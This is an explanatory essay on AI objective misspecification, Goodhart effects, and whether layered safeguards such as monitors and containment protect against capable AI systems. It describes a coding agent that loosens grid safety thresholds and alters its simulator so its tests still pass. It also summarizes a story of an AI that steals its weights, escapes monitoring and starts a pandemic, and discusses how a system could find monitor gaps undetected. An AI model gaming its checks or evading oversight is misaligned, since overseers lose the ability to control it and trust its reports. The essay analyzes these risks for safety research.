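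Imitation gives up much of what makes advanced AI attractive. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward a system for curing it, but only by scoring the outcome. Kraus notes that companies are already building agents that pursue goals with more autonomy, because such agents might be useful and profitable.

A system can also exploit a gap without searching for it while it runs. Training adjusts a model toward whatever earns a high score, so if the scoring has a gap, training may teach the model to exploit it. Developers can cause the same problem by accident if they test many versions of a model with one monitor and keep only those that pass. This selects for safe versions, but also for versions whose faults the monitor misses.

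### Whether using the gap scores higher

A gap is harmful only if the system has something to gain from it. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both changes raise its score, but together they make a catastrophic blackout much more likely.

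In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a general reason to expect results like this. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, which can be very bad if people care about one of them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out conditions under which this happens. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective, which stands in for the real one but leaves out at least one attribute. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an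 attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The harm from this depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. Suppose people care about watch time (a) and well-being (b), which can't add up to more than 4. Their utility is (1 − e^(−a)) + (1 − e^(−b)), so each additional unit of either is worth less than the one before. A recommendation system optimizes only for watch time.

| Watch time | Well-being | Utility |
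|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 10 | −6 | −401 |

The system makes things better at first and then worse without limit. If well-being couldn't fall below 0, people would end up no worse off than they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, this second condition means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The proof also assumes that the robot optimizes its proxy completely and that the proxy never changes.

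The result no longer holds if people can relax these assumptions. If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute constant, any increase in a suitable proxy's score is a real improvement. However, it is hard to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. People can also update the proxy regularly to cover whatever they currently care about most. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates.

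According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that a proxy might include everything people care about but simplify how they weigh one thing against another. Cross and colleagues find that such a proxy can still lead to bad outcomes. In their example, a restaurant system that is designed to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. The system will still improve either one whenever it can do so without reducing the other, so the result can be no worse than the worst of the efficient outcomes.

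A small error can also matter because rewards add up over time. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a system a twentieth of the full reward for reaching something useful only as a means to its real goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a long time in a state that earns little, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the means forever.

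### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

A learned objective can also cover everything relevant and still contain errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when optimizing such an objective is still worthwhile. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the score as

U = V + X

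where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the new model's behavior departs from the original model's. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is meant to keep the model where its score is reliable. Suppose training raises the probability of scoring errors larger than t to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly as follows.

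| Original probability of an error above t | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

If the error in the score has a heavy tail, the model can get a very high average score by occasionally producing an extremely overrated output, with almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that some models can reach any average score this way while being no more useful than the original. When the error has a light tail, this strategy incurs a large penalty. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it, then loosening the penalty increases the best model's true value without limit.

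They find a similar contrast when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and continues to raise it. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is probably due to one huge error, so the selected outputs eventually become no better than average. But the selected outputs keep getting better if errors are light-tailed enough and independent of true value, so strongly optimizing an imperfect objective does not always fail.

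The independence assumption matters because even light-tailed errors can mislead an optimizer if they depend on true value. Suppose a score is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores will go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, even though the noise is light-tailed and averages to zero. Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true value probably do depend on each other in practice. They suggest that this could explain why too much optimization made models worse in earlier experiments.

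"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. One test used 30,000 random sequences of text, and another used 16,000 sequences written by a language model. A search for inputs with unusually high scores could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Future reward models might also behave differently. The paper uses "catastrophic" to mean only that the model ends up no more useful than it was before training. To show that this would lead to disaster, one would have to show that the overrated outputs are dangerous as well as useless.

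### Whether the search is strong enough

No real system can examine every option, so whether it finds a rare one depends on what guides its search. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, but someone who hears a click whenever a dial is in the right position needs at most a hundred tries. Without the clicks, they can only guess. Encryption relies on denying attackers this kind of guidance. The correct key to a 128-bit cipher exists, but trying every key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

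Against a limited optimizer, it matters how well hidden a gap is, as well as whether there is one. A monitor that shows a system how suspicious each of its attempts looked can make a gap easier to find, because the system can build on the attempts that looked less suspicious.

Developers could also limit the search on purpose. Cross and colleagues suggest looking into quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one. The table shows how likely a system is, over a thousand choices, to pick at least one option that gets past all the safeguards, assuming that all such options are among the highest-scoring.

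| Share of options that get through | Picks from all options | Picks from the best 1% | Picks from the best 0.01% | Always takes the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.996% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

Making the overlap a thousand times smaller greatly reduces the risk from a limited search, but it does nothing against a system that always finds the best option. The value of another layer therefore depends on how capable the system is.

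Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between what a system achieves by acting with no information and what it achieves by maximizing a random objective. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the whole world. They prove that, under certain conditions, making a highly capable system safe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Any particular safe outcome is probably unachievable, so the objective has to identify a huge number of alternatives.

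Marklund and colleagues assume in their main theorem that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, though people usually value similar outcomes similarly. They also consider a system that generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that it would still need a prohibitive amount of information. But they assume that it learns nothing from one group about another, so the result may overstate the difficulty.

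They also show that a limited amount of optimization can do better than acting without information, even when the objective contains little information about what people want. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will become harmful, so optimization by general-purpose AI should be limited on principle. Such a limit would reduce the value developers hope to get from more capable systems, which gives them a reason to set it too high.

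### Whether one use is enough

Most known cases of systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and developers could usually fix the objective afterward. One use of the gap is enough only if it leads to something people can't reverse.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI system called Sable gets past its guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. Kraus replies that people could make each step harder. AI companies and labs could improve their security, researchers could pay more attention to warning signs, and cheap language models could continuously review what a more powerful system writes. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, might also resist. If each of the five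 steps had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole plan would have only about a 3% chance of working.

An optimizer, however, can compare whole plans before it starts. If it can predict that one step will fail, it can choose a different plan or wait for a better opportunity. The obstacles then work like layers, and they again fail if any plan gets past all of them. A system that has copied itself beyond its developer's control may also be able to fail many times without anyone shutting it down, so the gap that let it escape could be the only one it needed.

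But this kind of planning requires accurate predictions. Training can test a reward model millions of times, but a system can't secretly rehearse against governments and laboratories, and one failed attempt might alert everyone. Kraus also doubts that even a superintelligence could develop new weapons quickly, since it might still have to run slow physical experiments. The premise is more plausible for escaping a monitor than for defeating humanity.

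### Systems with good goals

A system whose goals match people's has no reason to use a gap that would harm them, and might report it. Yudkowsky agrees, and concludes from the argument that designers should build a system that never searches for ways to cause harm, with other barriers only as a fallback. If an AI would harm people as soon as it became powerful enough, he thinks its designers have built such a search and are counting on it to find nothing.

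How close to perfect the goals have to be depends on where the errors are. In the railway example, the system causes a crash because it values the crash at 1 and the best outcome at 0.9. If it had valued the crash at 0.8, it would still have been badly wrong, but it would have let both trains go straight. An error is dangerous when it puts a harmful option above every acceptable one that the system can find, so the number of errors and their average size are poor measures of safety.

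Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce the dangerous kind of error. They compare training to evolution, which favored survival and reproduction but left people with a taste for ice cream. Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. He also thinks near-future AI systems might be both capable enough to help with alignment research and safe enough to use.

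The book replies that a system weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. It compares relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus thinks the book hasn't explained why the break between the two situations should be so clean. If capabilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to improve the safety of the next, and learn from failures while they are still survivable. But those failures would reveal only the gaps that the weaker systems could find.

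## Why several imperfect layers may be enough

Nuclear plants and airliners rarely have serious accidents, even though many of their safeguards have known gaps. Their designers rely on defense in depth, and many people who think developers can make advanced AI safe propose the same approach. But a reactor does not try to get around its own safety systems, as an advanced AI might, so whether the approach works for AI depends on what the inventors of defense in depth meant it to do.

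### From the battlefield to the reactor

The term "defense in depth" comes from warfare. A commander who defends in depth places several positions one behind another instead of putting every soldier on the front line. The attacker may break through the first position, but loses soldiers, time and surprise doing so, and the commander learns where the attack is coming and can send reserves there. The outer positions are meant to delay and expose the attacker, and the commander doesn't expect all of them to hold.

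Nuclear engineers adopted the term "defense in depth" for protection against accidents rather than a deliberate opponent. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's version, a plant has five levels of protection, and each later level is meant to handle what the one before it fails to stop.

| Level | What it does | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevents faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction |
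| 2 | Detects faults and brings the plant back to normal | Control and surveillance systems |
| 3 | Controls the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling, automatic safety systems |
| 4 | Controls severe accidents beyond those plans | Extra equipment, accident management |
| 5 | Limits the harm from radioactive releases | Evacuation and other off-site emergency measures |

By levels 4 and 5, the accident is already severe, and people can only limit the damage. A fifth level could not reduce the harm from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so layers against it have to work earlier.

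### Reason's Swiss-cheese model

The best-known picture of defense in depth comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied everyday mistakes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese.

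*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes a version of the Swiss cheese model written for doctors. Each slice is a layer of defense, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a surgeon or a written procedure, and each hole is a weakness in that layer. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through them all.

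Some holes come from active failures: the slips, mistakes and broken rules of people who work directly with the system, such as pilots, nurses or control-room operators. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create by decisions made long before the accident. A latent condition can weaken a layer directly, like a plant alarm that nobody trusts, or make active failures more likely, like understaffing. It may do no visible harm for years, until it combines with an active failure or an unusual circumstance to cause an accident.

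An earlier paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), gives figures for how much latent failures matter. An American nuclear industry institute had traced 180 significant events to 387 root causes. People were responsible for at least 92% of these causes, but the operators on duty initiated only about 8%. Most causes lay in maintenance or management decisions. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that a body carries without being ill. He argued that finding them in advance would do more good than trying to prevent each operator's next mistake.

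The holes in these layers open, close and move, unlike those in real cheese. An active failure is usually brief. For example, a distracted nurse starts paying attention again, or the next shift notices an open valve. Latent conditions last longer, but they also change as staff leave, equipment wears out and managers alter the rules. This movement can keep accidents rare. If each of three layers is out of action 10% of the time, at unrelated times, all three are out together 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. A hazard that arrives at random does harm only if it arrives during those hours.

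Reason analyzes the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, which happened during an electrical test on one of the reactors. The test plan required the staff to switch off the emergency core cooling system, so one layer was gone before anyone on duty had made a mistake. The reactor then became increasingly unstable, and the operators had to improvise in unfamiliar conditions. They broke plant procedures and switched off the remaining safety systems one after another, which set off the explosion. Reason counts these violations as active failures and finds latent failures behind them, including a Soviet system in which nobody reported mishaps, so the industry could not learn from them where the danger began.

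At Chernobyl, the same people disabled the layers in a row for the same purpose. The layers did not fail at unrelated moments, so the nine-hour calculation does not describe this accident. It comes closer to describing the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. An overworked crew, under pressure to keep a tight schedule, sailed with the bow doors open. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship lying nose-down. The tide had nothing to do with the staffing, and Reason holds that no single cause would have been enough. Cook (1998) generalizes this in *How Complex Systems Fail*, stating that complex systems have so many defenses that a catastrophe requires several failures.

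### What the critics dispute

Larouzee and Le Coze describe a wave of criticism that began in the 2000s. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, classed the model as "complex linear" because it includes management as well as front-line staff but still has causes adding up along a line. He thinks causes and effects act on each other. Sidney Dekker objected that the model treats an organization as a set of separable parts, which may lead managers to check the quality of each part and neglect the whole. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, called it a new version of the 1930s domino model, in which each event triggers the next. She added that it assumes barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly by chance. Reviews still classify the model differently. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups it with the domino model, while *How Metaphors of Organizational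 Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* treats it as a step beyond linear models.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers that the domino comparison confuses two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, as in a parallel system, the failure of one barrier is necessary for an accident but not sufficient, because any working barrier would prevent it and the next one normally holds. But Hopkins concedes in a note that barriers are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. The US health agency AHRQ likewise says the holes in medical defenses line up more often than they would if they were independent.

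Hopkins also thinks major accidents happen because barriers that people were counting on were not in place, and doubts that they come from several unlikely failures happening at once. Suppose a company relies on four independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time, and so expects all four to fail on one occasion in ten thousand. If neglect has put two of them out of action for months, the chance of total failure during those months is one in a hundred, but the company's calculation doesn't reflect the change.

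The model is popular, but people disagree about what it means. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 volunteers who said they knew the model well, most of whom worked in health-care quality. On average, 15.3 of their 23 answers matched his interpretation, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole, but only 32% chose adding a slice, which is what distinguishes defense in depth from ordinary repair.

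Reason made smaller claims for his ideas than many of their users do. In 1990 he called the pathogen comparison "far from being a workable theory" and wrote that it would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. In 1997 he worried that investigators had gone too far in tracing accidents to remote causes. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, criticized a dogmatic search for latent conditions, even when the main cause might have been ordinary human error. Reason later acknowledged that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense.

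Larouzee and Le Coze conclude that the model is still relevant because people with different training can use it to discuss the same accident, and because it draws attention to senior managers' decisions. They would set aside the dispute over whether it is linear. They also suggest that some critics had reputations to make or rival methods to sell, though Reason helped to run a consulting firm. Leveson's point about independence still holds whatever the critics' motives, and the arithmetic of defense in depth depends much more on whether the layers are independent than on whether the model is linear.

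The model is also hard to apply to AI because Reason did not build it for opponents who plan. Perneger notes that it emphasizes randomness over deliberate action. Reason did list sabotage among unsafe acts, but his model does not account for someone who watches for the holes to line up. A random hazard would have to arrive during nine particular hours of the year, whereas an attacker who could see the state of all three layers would wait for those hours. The older, military idea fits such an attacker better, because its outer positions are meant to slow the attack and reveal it.

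### Who proposes layers for AI

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes layering its defenses so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur", and cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as precedents. The layers include training a model to follow safety values and resist adversarial inputs, as well as measures outside the model, such as monitoring after release and information security.

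In October 2025 OpenAI described five layers, ordered from the inside of the model outward. Value alignment concerns what the system fundamentally cares about, and goal alignment concerns how it follows instructions. Reliability includes expressing uncertainty on hard tasks, and adversarial robustness means withstanding targeted attacks. The outermost layer, systemic safety, covers protections that do not rely on the AI's intelligence or alignment, such as limits on the data and devices it can use. Only systemic safety is clearly a separate layer, because the other four are properties of the same trained model. A model that pretended to share its developer's values might also pretend to follow instructions, and estimating its uncertainty well would not stop it.

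Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety separates the roles of its layers more clearly. Training is meant to produce an aligned model, while monitoring and access controls are meant to prevent harm if the model turns out to be misaligned. Neel Nanda, who leads a DeepMind team that studies models' internal workings, argued the same year that such research will not reliably detect deception but is worth having as one layer among several. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, has used Reason's Swiss cheese model to argue for pursuing several lines of safety research at once, so that each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

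Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, does not expect any single idea to solve AI safety. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he compares it to computer security, which also depends on many measures. He thinks work on data collection, testing and monitoring has to start now, because a later discovery will be of little use if developers cannot put it into practice.

### What the argument needs

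By the parallel formula, four independent layers that each fail 30% of the time would fail together only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the time. For this to be reassuring about a system that may resist its safeguards, four things have to be true:

1. Each layer could stop the failure without help from the others.
2. The layers have different gaps.
3. The system cannot learn how all the layers work without somebody noticing.
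4. When one layer fails, people see it and repair it before the rest fail too.

Supporters of layering try to make the layers act separately and have different gaps by combining measures that work in different ways. Training methods are meant to give a system good goals. Limits on its memory or computing power make it worse at searching for harmful options. Containment, such as restricted access, tripwires and automatic shutdown, is meant to block harm even from a system with bad goals. A flaw in the training data has no obvious connection with a flaw in the access controls. Claiming independence would be much less plausible for three training methods that all rely on the same human raters. The formula cannot show how often real safeguards fail together, so that has to be measured.

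The formula also leaves out how layers can strengthen one another. Limiting how hard a system can search protects every other layer, so supporters think the gaps in different layers can stay separate in practice.

### Searching without setting off an alarm

An optimizer that compares whole plans before acting has to know which safeguards it faces. Developers could keep some of them secret, and a system that tests its surroundings to discover them may give itself away. Barak makes a related point that someone misusing AI needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every query. If a monitor has only a 5% chance of noticing each suspicious query, a person who sends a hundred of them has about a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed.

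The same reasoning applies to a system that searches by trial and error. Let s be the probability that an attempt gets past every layer, and let d be the probability that it instead sets off an alarm and people stop the system for good. The probability that the system gets through before they stop it is

s / (s + d)

For the three layers in the earlier example of random inputs, s is one in a million.

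| Chance that an attempt ends the search | Chance that the system gets through first |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| None | 100% |

As in the argument from search, the search eventually succeeds if there is no alarm, but it almost always fails if an alarm catches just one attempt in a hundred.

This protection disappears if the system can search for a gap without setting off an alarm. It might practice on a copy of the monitor or read a description of it. Language models learn from the public internet, where developers publish many of their safety methods. Keeping those methods secret would prevent outside experts from checking them. A system might also behave well for a long time, until it had worked out a plan. The premise is more plausible for a system that has to learn by trial and error than for one that can find the gap by reasoning.

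### Seeing and repairing a failure

Repair matters most when many copies of a system are running. Suppose ten thousand copies search separately, each with the 0.01% chance of success from the table. If people stop only the copies they catch, the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. If the first catch leads them to stop every copy until they have closed the gaps, the probability stays at about 0.01%.

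OpenAI relies on this kind of learning in its policy of iterative deployment, which is to release increasingly capable systems in steps and use the experience to make the next ones safer. But layers can make failures harder to see. Reason warned in 1990 that elaborate defenses in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it. When one layer fails and the others hold, no accident draws attention to the failure.

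Inspecting layers more often can greatly reduce the time they are out of action together. Suppose two layers each fail silently once in a thousand days on average and stay out of action until an inspection. If inspectors check each layer every 200 days, at unrelated times, both are out together for about 77 hours a year. If they check every day, both are out together for about eight seconds a year. The layers are equally well built in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from how soon people notice a failure.

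Repair can also be slow. Barak points out that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took fifty years to cut the death rate per kilometer roughly a hundredfold. He does not think AI developers have that long. Experts knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

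### Whether safeguards only postpone the failure

Even layers that work well for a time might do harm in the end. Two of the philosophers behind *AI Survival Stories* develop this objection in a paper with Josh Dever. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is four feet above the ground and certain to fall at some point. She asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. The paper argues that safety measures for AI could work like the chalk:

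1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

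It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because sterilizing them doesn't obviously make them more dangerous over time.

An optimist can deny that failure is certain. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that making failures rarer is not enough, since a rarer failure tends to come later, when AI is more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can, for several reasons. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Each step toward perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. And if safety and danger stay roughly in balance, danger will sometimes be ahead of safety.

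Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly the risk falls. If every new generation of AI has a 10% chance of failing, one of them eventually will. If the chance starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the probability that none ever fails is about 81%. Layers could in principle achieve this without any near-perfect component, because each added independent layer that works half the time halves the risk. This answers the point about perfection, but not the one about fallible people. If one organization runs all the layers and has a 1% chance per generation of making a mistake that disables them together, no number of layers can bring the risk below 1%, and some generation will eventually fail. The objection and the case for layers therefore both depend on how independent the layers can be.

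Others would accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that some harm is irreversible. They also think mitigation could spread failures out over time, which is bad if damage grows steeply. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But they concede that a measure that makes a fall both less likely and less severe, such as handles fixed to the rock, could be a good idea even if it lets the climber go higher. Containment and automatic shutdown may be like the handles, making AI failures both less likely and less severe.

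One could also object that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. In an example the paper discusses, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree that one should save the village. They doubt that AI is similar, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway, and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Here, letting the village be destroyed would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of losing the town by more than about 7 percentage points.

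They are also skeptical that people would learn enough from a first failure, since the same argument against safety measures would apply to the next climb. But layers let developers learn without a failure in the paper's sense. If a monitor catches a system trying to copy itself to an outside computer, developers learn something about its goals without anyone dying, much as a climber can learn from a slip when the rope holds. Developers may then take the incident as a reason to stop, or as proof that their safeguards are strong enough for a more capable system.

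One commenter on a forum post of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's abstract suggested that the argument assumes its conclusion. Another said it overlooks pausing or halting development, the measure that safety advocates such as Yudkowsky mainly argue for. A pause is unlike chalk because it stops the climb, and the paper lists bans on some kinds of AI research among the policies its argument might support. The paper's argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that reassure developers enough to build more powerful systems. It has little force against an arrangement in which developers stop when one layer fails.

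## When layers fail together

Dung and Mai use the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 to show how much the case for layers depends on independence. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. A developer who tested each technique separately would get the same results in both cases.

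Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail from one shared cause. The definition Rausand uses in *Risk Assessment* also requires a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes the components to that cause. For example, a flood can disable two backup generators if both are in the basement. The flood is the shared cause, and the basement location is the coupling factor. Moving one generator upstairs keeps a flood from disabling both, even if floods remain as frequent. In safety assessments of nuclear plants, common-cause failures are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable.

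### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include common causes in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of n layers fails with probability p, all of them fail together with probability

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every layer fails independently. The table gives the results for p = 0.1.

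| Layers | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

With β = 0.1, three layers fail together about 1.07% of the time instead of 0.1%. Adding layers can't bring this below 1%, because each extra layer only reduces the chance that they all fail independently. A fourth layer would lower the risk from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving β would lower it to 0.59%. Once a system has a few layers, making them less alike can do more good than adding another.

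The model is crude because it treats all the layers as identical and assumes that a shared cause disables every one of them, when it might disable only two out of five. Engineers also need a value for β, which they usually estimate from records of past failures. Such records are scarce for software, and probably scarcer for AI safeguards.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some software engineers hoped to make programs fail independently by having different people write them. In N-version programming, N people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson published a large test of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

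Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests. Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs.

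But the programs often failed together. Two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Three or more failed together 704 times, compared with less than one expected. One Irvine program was correct 99.9% of the time but failed on all 323 inputs where one of the Virginia programs failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for that program.

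About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same answer as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can be false after a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

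Extra versions would still have helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a randomly chosen program fails on about 700 inputs per million, a random pair fails together on about 13, and a random group of three on about 1. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on about 0.4 inputs per million. The beta-factor model, fitted to the pairs, would predict about 12 for three programs, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every program. In the experiment, most shared faults affected only some of the programs. The model's floor therefore applies only to causes that affect every layer.

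Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the formula for independent failures predicts, though it could still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

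Experiments can show that layers are dependent, but they can't establish independence where it would matter most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Testers would need about 30 billion trials without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that Dung and Mai's ten techniques fail together less than once in ten billion trials.

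### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Independent failure is more plausible for hardware than for software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that redundant hardware protects against parts wearing out, while redundant software has to protect against design mistakes. Two identical pumps may wear out in different years, but two programs with the same design mistake can fail on the same input.

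Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others. A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 makes this precise. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if a programmer chosen at random writes it. Two programs written in complete isolation both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is what independence would predict. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than independence predicts even if the programmers never influence each other.

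Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while each program has a 50% chance of failing on the other 1%. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, a hundred times higher. For three programs, the true figure is ten thousand times higher than it would be under independence.

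Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that people write by different methods, A and B. The probability of a joint failure becomes

E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example, if method B had trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. So two layers need to use methods that fail under different conditions, and keeping their builders apart isn't enough to ensure this.

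Language models have made this an immediate practical problem. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are again experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But versions from a single model may have more in common than programs written by 27 students. Using models from different companies might help less than it appears to, since the models learn from much of the same public text.

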